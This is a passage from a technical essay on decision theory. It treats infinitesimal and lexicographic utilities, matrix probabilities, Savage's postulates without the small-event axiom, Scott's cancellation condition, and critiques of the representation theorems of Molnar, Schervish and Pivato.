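| A | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

1. Set u(0, 0) = 0. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so P₁·u(0, 1) = P₂·u(0, 1).
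2. A dollar is better than nothing, so u(0, 1) is positive and we can divide by it. This gives P₁ = P₂.
3. The agent is also indifferent between C and D, so P₁·u(1, 0) = P₂·u(1, −1). Since the probabilities are equal and positive, u(1, 0) = u(1, −1).
4. But saving a species is better than saving it and losing a dollar, so u(1, 0) must be greater than u(1, −1).

If utility is linear in species and dollars, step 3 means that a dollar has utility zero.

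This agent comes very close to having an expected utility. Give the two states the weights 1 and 1 + ε, and give (a, b) the utility a + εb. The weighted sum is

(xₐ + yₐ) + ε(x_b + yₐ + y_b) + ε²y_b.

The first two terms reproduce the agent's ranking, and the last can only break ties. The weighted sum therefore agrees with every strict preference, but it may rank one option above another when the agent is indifferent between them.

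This escape is not available if the value of an act is instead (xₐ + yₐ, 2x_b + y_b), so that dollars count double in state 1. The agent still ranks outcomes the same way in both states. A 60% chance of a dollar in state 1 has value (0, 1.2), and a dollar for certain in state 2 has value (0, 1). The agent prefers the 60% chance, so 0.6P₁ > P₂. If the prize is saving a species, the values are (0.6, 0) and (1, 0), so the agent prefers the certain prize in state 2, and 0.6P₁ < P₂. The two inequalities cannot both hold if each state has a single probability.

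Savage required that the agent's preference between betting on two events not depend on the prize. Both agents violate this. The original agent is indifferent about which state to bet on for a dollar but prefers to bet on state 2 for a species. With only two states, satisfying Savage's requirement would not be enough to split the expectation into probability times utility. If the value of an act is (3xₐ + yₐ, 2x_b + y_b), the agent prefers to bet on state 1 whatever the prize, but state 1 counts three times as much as state 2 for species and only twice as much for dollars.

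### Exchanging a dollar for a tiny chance of saving a species

Hammond obtains a single probability for each state even when utilities are infinite or infinitesimal. He assumes that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state, including lotteries with infinitesimal chances. He also assumes a continuity axiom, like Herzberg's, for mixtures with weights from the chosen field. With these assumptions, the earlier proof works even when c is infinitesimal.

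We can check how the species agent violates these axioms. Combining the pair into one number gives the value

xₐ + εx_b + (1 + ε)yₐ + εy_b.

If we extend this formula to lotteries with infinitesimal chances, we can compare a dollar for certain with a chance ε of saving a species. In state 1, both are worth ε, so the agent is indifferent. In state 2, the dollar is worth ε but the chance of saving a species is worth ε(1 + ε) = ε + ε², so the agent prefers the chance. This means the ranking is no longer state-independent. No other extension of this agent's preferences can satisfy all of Hammond's axioms, because the axioms would then imply that the probabilities and utilities we have just ruled out exist.

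This is a demanding form of state-independence. We can't test it with ordinary lotteries, because no roulette wheel has a slot with probability ε, and the species agent ranks ordinary lotteries the same way in both states. Those rankings don't reveal the exchange rate between a dollar and a chance of saving a species, because the agent prefers every positive real chance of saving a species to the dollar.

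Narens (1976), in *Utility-uncertainty Trade-Off Structures*, studied the same question without lotteries. In its simple gambles, the agent wins a prize if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. The ranking of events must not depend on the prize, and the ranking of prizes must not depend on the event. There must also be enough events that, whenever x is better than y, winning x on some event is exactly as good as getting y for certain. If x is a species and y is a dollar, that event would have to be infinitely unlikely.

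Even under these assumptions, the value of a gamble need not be a product. Narens shows that a further condition, distributivity, is necessary and sufficient for the value to be an additive probability times a utility. Suppose that winning x on A is as good as winning y on C, and that winning x on B is as good as winning y on D. If A and B are disjoint, as are C and D, then winning x on "A or B" must be as good as winning y on "C or D". A linear value always satisfies distributivity, because the value of winning x on "A or B" is the value of winning x on A plus the value of winning x on B. The species agent violates the other requirement, that the ranking of events not depend on the prize.

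Narens's theorem for non-Archimedean preferences only partly splits the expectation into probability times utility. It divides prizes into classes so that real numbers can compare any two prizes in the same class, and each class has its own unit of utility. The probabilities are real and are additive for events that are not infinitesimal. Within a class, products of probability and utility rank gambles on these events correctly, except that gambles with equal products may differ by an infinitesimal event.

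### Probabilities that are matrices

Irving LaValle and Peter Fishburn accept agents like the species agent and use matrices instead of numbers as probabilities. They represent the utility of an outcome by a vector of real numbers and compare vectors lexicographically. In *Lexicographic State-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (1991), they found that a standard method for extracting probabilities from utilities then produces these matrices. Multiplying a utility vector by a matrix gives another vector, and the value of an act is the sum of these products over all states.

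For the species agent, the vector is (a, b). We can use the matrix [1 0; 0 1] for state 1 and [1 0; 1 1] for state 2, where semicolons separate rows. The matrix for state 2 turns (yₐ, y_b) into (yₐ, yₐ + y_b), as required.

Numerical probabilities sum to 1, and the corresponding standard form for these matrices makes them sum to the identity matrix, [1 0; 0 1]. To reach it, we halve the first entry of every act's value, and replace the second entry by half of itself minus a quarter of the old first entry. This does not change the lexicographic order. The matrices become

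P₁ = [1/2 0; −1/4 1/2] and P₂ = [1/2 0; 1/4 1/2].

Saving a species now has the value (1/2, −1/4) in state 1 and (1/2, 1/4) in state 2. A dollar has the value (0, 1/2) in either state. The diagonal entries give each state probability 1/2 at both levels, and the entries below the diagonal reflect the slight preference for saving a species in state 2. For the agent whose dollars count double in state 1, the standard matrices for states 1 and 2 are [1/2 0; 0 2/3] and [1/2 0; 0 1/3], so state 1 has probability 1/2 for species and 2/3 for dollars.

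*State-Independent Subjective Expected Lexicographic Utility* (LaValle and Fishburn 1992) assumes that every outcome is available in every state, and proves that the matrices for non-null states are then square and lower triangular, with positive numbers on the diagonal. In the two-level case, this is because state-independence requires the matrix [m n; k l] to turn every vector above zero into another vector above zero.

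- The vector (1, t) is above zero for every real t, so m + nt can never be negative. This requires n = 0.
- The vector (0, 1) is above zero, and the matrix turns it into (0, l), so l > 0.
- If m were 0, the matrix would turn (1, t) into (0, k + lt), which is below zero when t is sufficiently negative. So m > 0.

In general, these matrices can't be reduced to single numbers, or even to their diagonals.

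The agent learns from evidence much as before. When it learns that an event B has occurred, let P(B) be the sum of the matrices for the states in B. Multiplying each of those matrices on the left by the inverse of P(B) makes them sum to the identity again and preserves all preferences between acts that differ only on B. Unlike in the textbook formula, the order of multiplication matters, because matrix multiplication is not commutative.

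Fishburn and LaValle (1993), in *On Matrix Probabilities in Nonarchimedean Decision Theory*, examined the failure of Savage's requirement about bets and concluded that two events may be incomparable in probability, and that this can be widespread when utilities have many levels. For example, suppose we change the value for the agent whose dollars count double to (xₐ + 2yₐ, 2x_b + y_b). The agent would then rather bet on state 1 for a dollar but on state 2 for a species, so neither state is more probable in general, even though the agent has complete preferences between acts.

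The matrices can also have more rows than columns, according to Fishburn's survey *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty*. This happens when preferences between acts have more levels than preferences between outcomes. If outcomes have real utilities, each state's matrix has a single column, whose entries serve as that state's probabilities in a lexicographic list. For the earlier coin, with the list p₁ = (1/2, 1/2, 0), p₂ = (1/2, 0, 1/2), the columns are (1/2, 1/2) for heads, (1/2, 0) for tails and (0, 1/2) for the edge.

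The survey also describes a weakened Archimedean axiom that keeps the number of levels finite. The theory therefore leaves out agents whose preferences span infinitely many orders of magnitude, though a linear value in a large enough field can represent them. Fishburn and LaValle (1998) describe the approach as combining Hausner's lexicographic utility with Anscombe and Aumann's theory, and outline how to assess the vectors and matrices. *On the varieties of matrix probabilities in nonarchimedean decision theory* (1996) continues the matrix theory, and Fishburn and LaValle's *Subjective expected lexicographic utility with infinite state sets* (1998) uses two new axioms to cover infinitely many states.

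### Choosing a unit of value

We can keep numerical probabilities if we let the utility of an outcome depend on the state. We then need a unit for measuring value in each state, called a numeraire. A numeraire Z is a change, such as gaining a dollar or replacing the status quo with something better. The agent must want the change overall, and must never be averse to making it on just one event. The probability of an event B, relative to Z, is

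P_Z(B) = V(Z on B)/V(Z),

where "Z on B" means making the change only if B occurs. Like the probabilities we read off from bets, P_Z is finitely additive.

If there are finitely many states and none is null, we can choose a Z that the agent wants in every state and define the utility of outcome x in state s as V(x in s)/V(Z in s). Multiplying by P_Z(s) cancels V(Z in s), so the sum of probability times utility is V(f)/V(Z). For the species agent, let Z be saving a species in either state, which is worth 1 in state 1 and 1 + ε in state 2. The probabilities are then 1/(2 + ε) and (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), and a dollar has utility ε in state 1 and ε/(1 + ε) in state 2. The expected utility is correct only because a dollar's utility differs between the states.

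With infinitely many states, a single state may be null, and the formula for utility at that state becomes 0/0. Suppose the state is a point between 0 and 1. Prize a is better than prize b below 1/2, and b is better than a from 1/2 upwards. The agent values an act by its average chance of giving the better prize, weighted by ordinary length. Each point is null, so the agent is indifferent between acts that differ only at one point, and we can't tell from those preferences which prize is better there.

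The remedy is to assume that the states divide into non-null blocks. All states in a block have the same available outcomes, and the agent ranks these outcomes the same way given the whole block as given any non-null part of it. In the example, one block contains the points below 1/2 and the other contains the rest. If all the states form a single block, this is the usual assumption of state-independence. If every state is its own block, which is possible only when no state is null, the assumption imposes no restriction. In an intermediate case, the states specify both exchange rates and the weather, but the value of the prizes depends only on the exchange rates, so all the states with the same exchange rates can form one block.

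We can now measure utility on whole blocks. Let Z be a change that is constant on each block and that the agent wants on every block. If state s is in block B, the utility of x in s is V(x on B)/V(Z on B).

### An expected value that is not a sum

Suppose the preferences are complete and respect dominance, and the states divide into such blocks. Then, by a general theorem, V(f)/V(Z) is an expected value of the state-dependent utility of f with respect to the probability P_Z. If the preferences respect weak dominance, P_Z is regular. This appears to solve the separation problem for any number of states.

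However, the theorem uses "expected value" in a weak sense. An expected value W assigns a number to each utility function on the states and has the following properties.

- It gives the constant 1 the value 1.
- It never decreases when utility increases in every state.
- It gives the function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere the probability of the event.
- It satisfies W(rf + sg) = rW(f) + sW(g) for all real r and s.

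If a utility function takes finitely many values, all real, these properties make W the usual sum of probability times utility. They don't guarantee this for infinitesimal utilities, because we can't take an infinitesimal factor outside W.

The species agent shows the difference. The agent ranks outcomes the same way in both states, so we may treat the two states as one block. Let Z again be saving a species in either state, which has the value 2 + ε. The probabilities are the same as before, but now the utility of an outcome is the same in both states. For (a, b) it is

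((2 + ε)a + 2εb)/(2 + ε) = a + ηb, where η = 2ε/(2 + ε).

Consider a dollar in state 1 and nothing in state 2. By the theorem, its expected utility is V(f)/V(Z) = ε/(2 + ε). But the probability of state 1 times the utility of a dollar is

(1/(2 + ε))·η = 2ε/(2 + ε)²,

which is slightly smaller. For a dollar in state 2, the product is 2ε(1 + ε)/(2 + ε)², which is slightly larger than ε/(2 + ε). The agent is indifferent between these acts, and W gives them equal values, but the sum of probability times utility favours the dollar in state 2.

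For the agent whose dollars count double in state 1, the sum can reverse a strict preference. With the same numeraire, each state has probability 1/2 and a dollar has utility 3ε/2. The sum is 0.45ε for a 60% chance of a dollar in state 1 and 0.75ε for a certain dollar in state 2. The correct values of V(f)/V(Z) are 0.6ε and 0.5ε, so the agent prefers the 60% chance. W therefore represents the preferences correctly, but P_Z and the utilities do not determine it.

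### Why the probability depends on the unit

Even when the sum is correct, changing the numeraire changes the probabilities. Suppose an agent values a payment of x dollars in state 1 and y dollars in state 2 at (x + y)/2. With the dollar as numeraire, each state has probability 1/2. Now suppose a euro is worth $1 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. A euro in state 1 has the value 1/2 and a euro in state 2 has the value 1, so the probabilities relative to the euro are 1/3 and 2/3. The payments are x and y/2 euros, and their expected value is

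(1/3)·x + (2/3)·(y/2) = (x + y)/3.

This ranks payments the same way as (x + y)/2 because preferences determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, as in the earlier example of rain.

In the example with prizes a and b, let the numeraire raise the chance of the better prize from 0 to 1/2 at every point. The middle half of the interval, from 1/4 to 3/4, then has probability 1/2. If the numeraire instead raises the chance at each point from 0 to that point's distance from the nearer end, the middle half has probability 3/4.

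Changing the numeraire can give positive probability to an event that had none. Let the states be the positive integers, and let G pay n dollars in state n. An agent considers bounded gambles, G restricted to finite sets of states or their complements, and all combinations of these. Far enough out, each combination equals a bounded gamble plus some multiple α of G. The agent values the combination at its average payoff over the first ten states plus 2α. Strictly dominant gambles are always better, but weakly dominant ones need not be. A gamble that pays a dollar in every state above 10 is worth 0, so with the dollar as numeraire, those states together have probability 0. But G is worth 5.5 + 2 = 7.5, of which 2 comes from the states above 10, so with G as numeraire, they have probability 2/7.5 = 4/15.

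A natural way to avoid this dependence is to allow only numeraires that change the outcome in the same way in every state. With real, state-independent utilities, all such numeraires give the same probabilities, because each changes the value in state s by qₛ times the same real number. For the species agent, the probabilities still differ. Saving a species gives state 1 probability 1/(2 + ε), while gaining a dollar gives it ε/(2ε) = 1/2. For the agent whose dollars count double in state 1, saving a species gives that state probability 1/2, and gaining a dollar gives it 2/3.

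With finitely many states, a given V is the sum over states of probability times a state-independent utility exactly when all uniform changes from the status quo give the same probabilities. If every such change gives state s the same probability P(s), then Vₛ(x) = P(s)·V(x in every state), so V(x in every state) can serve as the utility of x. Conversely, if V is such a sum, the utility cancels from the formula for P_Z, so the probabilities are the same for every uniform change.

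Even when these numeraires agree, the probabilities may not be the agent's beliefs, since the agent might enjoy every outcome twice as much in state 1. Treating an outcome as equally valuable in every state is a convention, and we can't confirm it from preferences between acts alone.

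## Can Savage's theorem for acts be proved without his small-event axiom?

Every representation so far has relied on adding gambles or mixing lotteries. Savage's acts can't be combined in either way, since a picnic and a museum visit have no sum and his framework has no roulette wheel to choose between them. He gets his probabilities from his sixth postulate, the small-event axiom, which also excludes infinitesimals. Without it, the other six postulates allow some preferences that no probability can represent, whatever ordered field its values come from.

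### The seven postulates

The argument uses Molnar's numbering of Savage's postulates and depends on the exact form of the last two. An act f is better than g given event A if f is better whenever we change the two acts to agree outside A.

1. The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. Only the states where two acts differ matter.
3. The agent ranks outcomes the same way given every event that is not null.
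4. The agent ranks bets on events the same way for every prize.
5. Some outcome is better than some other.
6. Suppose f is better than g, and let x be any outcome. Then we can divide the states into finitely many cells so that f stays better than g if we replace the outcomes of either act with x on any one cell.
7. If f is better given A than each outcome that g yields on A, then f is at least as good as g given A. The same holds if each outcome that f yields on A is better than g given A.

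The sixth postulate has two roles, one of which is Archimedean. It requires some cell of a partition to be so unlikely that the agent would risk death on it to gain a penny.

The postulate also provides a scale for measuring probability. If A is more likely than B, it gives a partition so fine that B together with any one cell is still less likely than A. Savage used this to show that, for every n, the states divide into n equally likely events. If an event is at least as likely as k of these together but less likely than k + 1 of them, its probability lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n, and increasing n narrows these bounds to a single value. The equally likely events replace Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel, and we lose them when we drop the postulate.

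### Four comparisons that no probability fits

Suppose the only outcomes are $1 and nothing. Every act is then a bet on an event, so ranking acts means ranking events by likelihood. Postulates 1 to 5 require this ranking to be complete and transitive. No event can be less likely than the impossible event, and the certain event must be more likely than the impossible one. Adding the same new states to two events must not change their order. De Finetti conjectured that with finitely many states, every such ranking agrees with some probability. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking of the 32 events on five states.

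We can build a ranking with the same defect by giving the states these weights:

a = 13, b = 2, c = 6, d = 10, e = 22.

We rank events by total weight, except that we rank {a, b, d}, which weighs 25, above {c, e}, which weighs 28. No other event weighs between 25 and 28, so the ranking is still transitive. The two events share no states and together contain all five, so there are no states we could add to both or remove from both. The exception therefore doesn't conflict with any other comparison.

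The ranking includes these four comparisons.

| More likely | Less likely | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | {b, d} | 13 and 12 |
| {c, d} | {a, b} | 16 and 15 |
| {b, e} | {a, d} | 24 and 23 |
| {a, b, d} | {c, e} | 25 and 28 (the exception) |

A probability P that agreed with them would have to satisfy

P(a) > P(b) + P(d),
P(c) + P(d) > P(a) + P(b),
P(b) + P(e) > P(a) + P(d),
P(a) + P(b) + P(d) > P(c) + P(e).

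The left sides and the right sides both add up to 2P(a) + 2P(b) + P(c) + 2P(d) + P(e). Strict inequalities add up to a strict inequality in every ordered field, so this total would have to be greater than itself. Allowing infinitesimals does not remove the contradiction, because the argument uses only addition and order.

This agent satisfies every postulate except the sixth. The third holds because adding a state to a bet always improves it, and the fourth holds trivially because there is only one prize. The seventh applies only if f yields $1 throughout A or g yields nothing throughout A, and in either case f is at least as good as g given A. The sixth fails because a bet on b is better than nothing, but in any partition of the states, replacing the $1 with nothing on the cell containing b leaves a bet that never pays.

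Adding equally likely events is not enough either. Let the states be the points from 0 to 1 together with a, b, c, d and e. Suppose the agent compares two events first by a finitely additive probability on the points that extends length, and uses the ranking above only to break ties. The interval divides into n equally likely parts for every n, but the four comparisons still hold. The differences in likelihood between the events they compare are smaller than any of these parts, however large n is, so the parts can't be used to measure them.

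### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a condition that excludes all such contradictions. Take two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, with repeats allowed, such that every state belongs to exactly as many of the A's as of the B's. Scott's cancellation condition requires that if each Aᵢ is at least as likely as Bᵢ, then each Aᵢ is exactly as likely as Bᵢ. The four comparisons above violate it, because a, b and d appear twice in each column, and c and e appear once in each.

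Any ranking that agrees with a probability satisfies Scott's condition, since the probabilities of the two lists have equal sums. Conversely, suppose a complete ranking of the events on finitely many states agrees with no real probability. Then some of its comparisons, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to a contradiction, by a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. An event either contains a state or doesn't, so the coefficients in these inequalities are whole numbers, and we can choose whole-number multipliers. Repeating each comparison as many times as its multiplier gives two lists that violate Scott's condition.

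We may need to combine many comparisons to find a contradiction. Conder and Slinko (2003) report in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture* that, for n states with n at least 5, checking combinations of up to n + 1 comparisons is always enough, but checking only those of up to n − 2 is not. Peter Fishburn had shown that combinations of up to four are enough for five states and conjectured that n − 1 are always enough. Conder and Slinko disproved the conjecture. Each instance of the condition still involves only finitely many rankings, so we can check it against how a decision-maker ranks acts, as *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) notes we can do for Savage's axioms.

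An ultrafilter extends the result to infinitely many states. *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability* (Narens, 1974) describes Scott's techniques as solving finite sets of inequalities, and proves representation theorems for both Archimedean and non-Archimedean rankings.

1. Let 𝒜 be an algebra of events, which means a collection closed under complements and finite unions. Suppose the agent's ranking of 𝒜 satisfies Scott's condition.
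2. Any finitely many events in 𝒜 generate a finite subalgebra F, which divides the states into finitely many cells. By the finite result, some real probability P_F agrees with the ranking of the events in F.
3. Use the finite subalgebras as positions. Choose an ultrafilter under which, for each event A, the subalgebras containing A form a large collection. This is possible because any finitely many events lie together in some finite subalgebra.
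4. Let P(A) be the class of the family whose term at F is P_F(A), or 0 if A is not in F.

If F contains the events A and B, then P_F is additive and ranks A and B correctly. P is therefore finitely additive, and A is at least as likely as B exactly when P(A) ≥ P(B). So a complete ranking of events agrees with a nonstandard probability if and only if it satisfies Scott's condition, the certain event is more likely than the impossible one, and no event is less likely than the impossible one. This theorem does not assume an Archimedean axiom or small events.

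### From bets to acts with many outcomes

Scott's condition is about bets. Acts with more than two outcomes also require utilities, and suitable utilities may not exist even when a probability does. For example, the agent from the previous section, for whom state 1 counts three times as much as state 2 for species but only twice as much for dollars, satisfies every postulate except the sixth. But species would require P₁ = 3P₂ and dollars would require P₁ = 2P₂. Scott's condition holds because there are only two states, so a nonstandard probability agrees with the agent's ranking of events, but it can't be combined with utilities to represent the ranking of acts.

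Some hyperreal probability and hyperreal utility represent an agent's preferences over acts that each have finitely many outcomes if and only if, for every finite set of these acts, some real probability and real utility represent the agent's preferences within that set.

In one direction, a hyperreal representation of finitely many acts solves a finite list of equations and inequalities, so by transfer the list also has a real solution. In the other direction, we choose a real probability P_D and utility u_D for each finite set D of acts, and combine them with a fine ultrafilter. The expected utility of an act is a finite sum of products, so its hyperreal value is the class of the expected utilities computed with P_D and u_D. For any two acts, those expected utilities are in the right order at every D that contains both.

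This test is harder to apply than Scott's because its inequalities multiply unknown probabilities by unknown utilities and so are no longer linear. It also lacks the short list of principles that made Savage's theorem persuasive, each of which one can accept or reject on its own merits.

### Allowing countably many cells

Molnar keeps Savage's other six postulates and weakens the sixth by allowing partitions with countably many cells instead of finitely many. This is supposed to yield a unique countably additive nonstandard probability that agrees with the agent's ranking of events, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. For every event A and every hyperreal ρ from 0 to 1, some part of A is supposed to have exactly ρ times A's probability.

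An ordinary agent of Savage's kind is a counterexample to this. Let the states be the positive integers and the outcomes be $1 and nothing. Let P(A) be the standard part of the probability we calculated for A in the integer lottery. P is a finitely additive, real-valued probability, and P(A) equals the natural density of A, or its long-run frequency, whenever that density exists. The agent prefers whichever bet has the higher probability P of paying $1.

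All seven original postulates hold. For the sixth, suppose one bet is more likely to win than another by more than 1/n. Grouping the integers by remainder modulo n gives n cells of probability 1/n, and changing either bet on one cell does not reverse the preference. Splitting one of these cells into single integers gives a countably infinite partition with the same property, so the weakened postulate also holds.

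Each integer is null for this agent, since a single ticket has a long-run frequency of 0. The agent is indifferent between a bet on ticket 7 and nothing, so any probability that agrees with the ranking must give ticket 7 the value 0. Countable additivity would then give the whole set of states probability 0, as in the original argument about the integer lottery. This refutation works under any definition of infinite sums of hyperreals in which zeros add up to zero.

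The other parts of the conclusion fail for the same agent. The n remainder classes are equally likely, so each must have probability exactly 1/n. Every non-null event is more likely than each of these classes when n is large enough, so no event has a positive infinitesimal probability. But the theorem's conclusion requires events with every hyperreal probability.

Uniqueness also fails. By the axiom of choice, there is a function λ on the real numbers with λ(x + y) = λ(x) + λ(y), λ(1) = 0 and λ(1/√2) = 1. If ε is a positive infinitesimal, P(A) + ελ(P(A)) is a second finitely additive probability. It represents the same ranking as P, because the added term is too small to reverse a difference between real numbers, but it differs from P on any event with P(A) = 1/√2.

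### Where the proof fails

Molnar applies the transfer principle to Savage's theorem, which turns the finite partition in the sixth postulate into a hyperfinite one, with cells numbered from 1 to some hypernatural n that may be infinite. Each of the three remaining steps to the stated theorem contains an error.

- Molnar claims that at most countably many hypernaturals lie below n, so that the partition is countable. As we saw, there are uncountably many whenever n is infinite. The supporting argument treats the set of integer sequences that stay below a given sequence as countable, but even the sequences made up only of 1s and 2s are uncountable.
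- Transfer turns the state space S into its extension *S, and Molnar then writes S for *S on the ground that neither has any assumed structure. But the transferred theorem covers only internal acts and internal events on *S, and an infinite S is not an internal subset of *S.
- The finite additivity of Savage's probability becomes additivity over internal hyperfinite lists of events. Molnar reads this as countable additivity, but a list indexed by exactly the ordinary positive integers is not internal.

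The second error also defeats the purpose of the theorem. By transfer, the extension of an agent's preferences to *S satisfies the hyperfinite version of the sixth postulate if and only if the original preferences satisfy Savage's version. An agent who refuses to risk death for a penny at any real odds violates both versions, so the transferred theorem does not apply to that agent's preferences over acts on S.

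Transfer gives a theorem about internal preferences over internal acts on a hyperreal state space, similar to Herzberg's theorem for lotteries with hyperreal probabilities. For example, suppose the states are the hyperreals from 0 to 1, with length as probability, and death has utility −ω. If the states are divided into ω² equal cells, each cell has probability 1/ω², which is small enough that the agent would risk death on it for a penny. But the agent has to rank acts on the hyperreal states rather than on the original ones, as Savage's agent does.

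### What the weakened postulate requires

The weakened postulate makes each individual state null. Suppose some state s were not null. Let x be better than y, let g yield y in every state, and let f yield x in s and y in every other state. By the third postulate, f is better than g. The weakened postulate then provides a partition such that f remains better than g when we replace f's outcomes with y on any one cell. But replacing them on the cell that contains s turns f into g, which is not better than itself.

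The argument does not depend on the number of cells, so it also applies to Savage's own postulate, and allowing more cells does not help. Molnar's motivating example was a bet that loses $1000 if a die comes to rest on an edge. If landing on an edge is described as a single state, the postulate makes the agent indifferent to the bet. The same is true of a bet that loses if a coin tossed forever lands heads every time, since an infinite sequence of tosses is a single state. Regularity therefore fails, although a set of many states can still be non-null.

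If there are countably many states and all are null, the weakened postulate places no further restriction on preferences, because we can make each state its own cell, and changing an act on a null cell never changes a preference. The five-state contradiction can therefore still arise, as the following agent shows.

1. Divide the positive integers into five infinite classes by their remainders on division by 5, and call the classes a, b, c, d and e.
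2. Choose a free ultrafilter on each class. Say that an event covers a class if the event's members in that class form a large set.
3. Rank events by the classes they cover, using the five-state ranking above.

Two disjoint events never cover the same class, and their union covers exactly the classes that one or the other covers. The postulates that held for the five states therefore also hold for this agent's bets. Single integers cover no class, so they are null, and the weakened sixth postulate holds. But the four comparisons now apply to the classes. For example, the agent finds class a more likely than classes b and d together. The four inequalities again add up to a contradiction.

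So Molnar's theorem remains false even if we delete "unique" and "countably additive", because the postulates do not guarantee a finitely additive probability in any ordered field.

### Assuming that the agent can rank mixtures

Schervish, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *When no price is right*, take another approach and add finite mixtures of Savage's acts, which Savage did not use. For example, the equal mixture of f and g gives the agent, in each state, a lottery with equal chances of f's outcome and g's outcome in that state. By their Lemma 3.2, preferences that satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates can be extended to these mixtures in a way that meets the conditions of the linear theory. The proof uses Savage's own probability and utility to value each mixture by the average expected utility of its acts, so the agent has to make no further choices.

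The lemma therefore assumes the sixth postulate. For agents who violate it, Schervish and colleagues don't use Savage's postulates. They start with a set of acts, add their finite mixtures, and assume directly that the agent's preferences over all of these satisfy independence. The linear theorem then gives an expectation, possibly with infinitesimal values, which they restrict to the original acts. Under further assumptions about dominance and about how utility may vary between states, the result is an expected value of a state-dependent utility, in the weak sense described in the previous section.

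The assumption about mixtures is substantial. For the five-state agent, independence implies that a mixture of the four more likely bets in equal proportions is better than the same mixture of the four less likely ones. But both mixtures give a 1/2 chance of winning $1 in states a, b and d, and a 1/4 chance in states c and e. They are therefore the same act, and an act can't be better than itself, so no ranking of mixtures that respects independence can extend this agent's preferences.

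For bets, such an extension exists exactly when Scott's condition holds. If the condition fails, equal mixtures of the two lists lead to the same kind of contradiction. If it holds, some nonstandard probability agrees with the ranking of events, and we can rank mixtures by their overall probability of winning.

Extending the preferences may also require new judgments. Suppose there are two non-null states and the agent would rather bet on the first. This preference fits a probability for the first state of 0.6, 0.9, or 1/2 + δ for an infinitesimal δ, but these probabilities imply different rankings of mixtures. At 0.6, a 90% chance of $1 in the first state is better than a certain $1 in the second, but at 1/2 + δ it is worse. Savage's sixth postulate would have determined the ranking of mixtures by providing more events to compare. Without it, the agent has to say which mixture is better.

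### Assuming that all states are equally likely

A symmetry assumption can replace both small events and mixtures. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, assumes that there are infinitely many states and that the agent treats them alike, meaning that permuting an act's outcomes among finitely many states gives an equally good act. He also assumes that preferences are separable, which is Savage's second postulate.

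Pivato's first theorem compares acts that differ in only finitely many states. The agent's preferences among such acts satisfy the two conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

Σ [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states in which f and g differ. The utilities belong to an ordered group, which need not allow multiplication. This is enough because all states have the same weight, so no utility needs multiplying by a probability. No Archimedean axiom is involved, and the group may contain infinitesimals.

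The proof relies on having infinitely many states. If an act yields a fixed outcome o in all but finitely many states, only the number of times each other outcome occurs matters, since a permutation can move those outcomes to any states. We add two such acts by placing their outcomes other than o in different states, and there are always enough states to do this.

The same device rules out contradictions like the five-state one. Suppose f₁ is better than g₁ and f₂ is at least as good as g₂. We copy the first pair onto one block of states and the second pair onto another, with o everywhere else. By separability, the act combining f₁ and f₂ is better than the act combining g₁ and g₂. If every outcome occurred equally often in both combined acts, a permutation of the states would turn one into the other, so by symmetry the agent would have to be indifferent between them. Symmetry and separability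 therefore imply a cancellation condition like Scott's, which would otherwise have to be a separate axiom.

Pivato gives the example of an agent who always considers the worst outcomes first. Suppose the payoffs are $1, $2 and $3, with utilities −1, −ε and −ε². If two acts differ in only two states, this agent prefers $2 in both to $1 in one and $3 in the other, since −2ε is greater than −1 − ε². No real chance of a better payoff compensates for an additional state that pays $1. If the utilities were real numbers and $3 were better than $2, enough $3 payoffs could always compensate for one $1 payoff.

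Pivato compares acts that differ in infinitely many states by adding up their utilities over all states, using a suitable ultrafilter on the finite sets of states, as Benci and colleagues do. Dividing this sum by the numerosity of the set of states would give an average, so the agent in effect maximises expected utility under Benci and colleagues' uniform probability.

The second theorem needs a continuity condition. Suppose that for a collection of finite sets D that is large according to the ultrafilter, switching from g's outcomes to f's on D is an improvement, whatever the agent gets outside D. Then f must be better than g, and similarly for "at least as good". With this condition, the sums represent the agent's preferences over all acts, and the converse holds too. However, the condition depends on the ultrafilter, so it isn't stated purely in terms of the agent's preferences, as Savage's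 postulates are.

Pivato's theorems and Savage's apply to entirely different agents. Savage's sixth postulate makes every state null, whereas Pivato's symmetry condition makes no state null unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. In Savage's theorem, the agent's preferences determine a probability that need not be uniform, but in Pivato's theorems the symmetry condition alone makes it uniform. Pivato therefore suggests that his theorems are closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's than to Savage's.

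The continuity condition is also needed. Pivato considers an agent who ranks acts by the standard part of their average utility. These preferences are complete, separable and symmetric, but they ignore any difference confined to finitely many states, so the sums do not represent them. The agent who ranked bets on the integers by long-run frequency is an example.

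## What happens with countably infinite lotteries and unbounded utilities?

Pivato needed an extra continuity condition to compare acts that differ in infinitely many states, and lotteries with infinitely many outcomes raise a similar problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent gets outcome xₙ if the first head comes on toss n. Call this lottery G. Independence applies to mixtures of two lotteries. We can build any lottery with finitely many outcomes by repeating such mixtures, but we can't build G this way, so independence doesn't determine how the value of G depends on the values of its outcomes.

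For example, suppose an agent finds all the outcomes equally good and considers only G, lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and mixtures of these. Each such lottery gives xₙ the probability t/2ⁿ for all large n, where t is the weight of G in the mixture. Suppose the agent prefers lotteries with a larger t. Because t is a real number and linear in mixtures, the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including the Archimedean one. Yet the agent prefers G to every outcome it could yield. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* treats expected utility for infinite lotteries as a separate hypothesis, which the classical theorem suggests but does not prove.

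### Independence for countable mixtures

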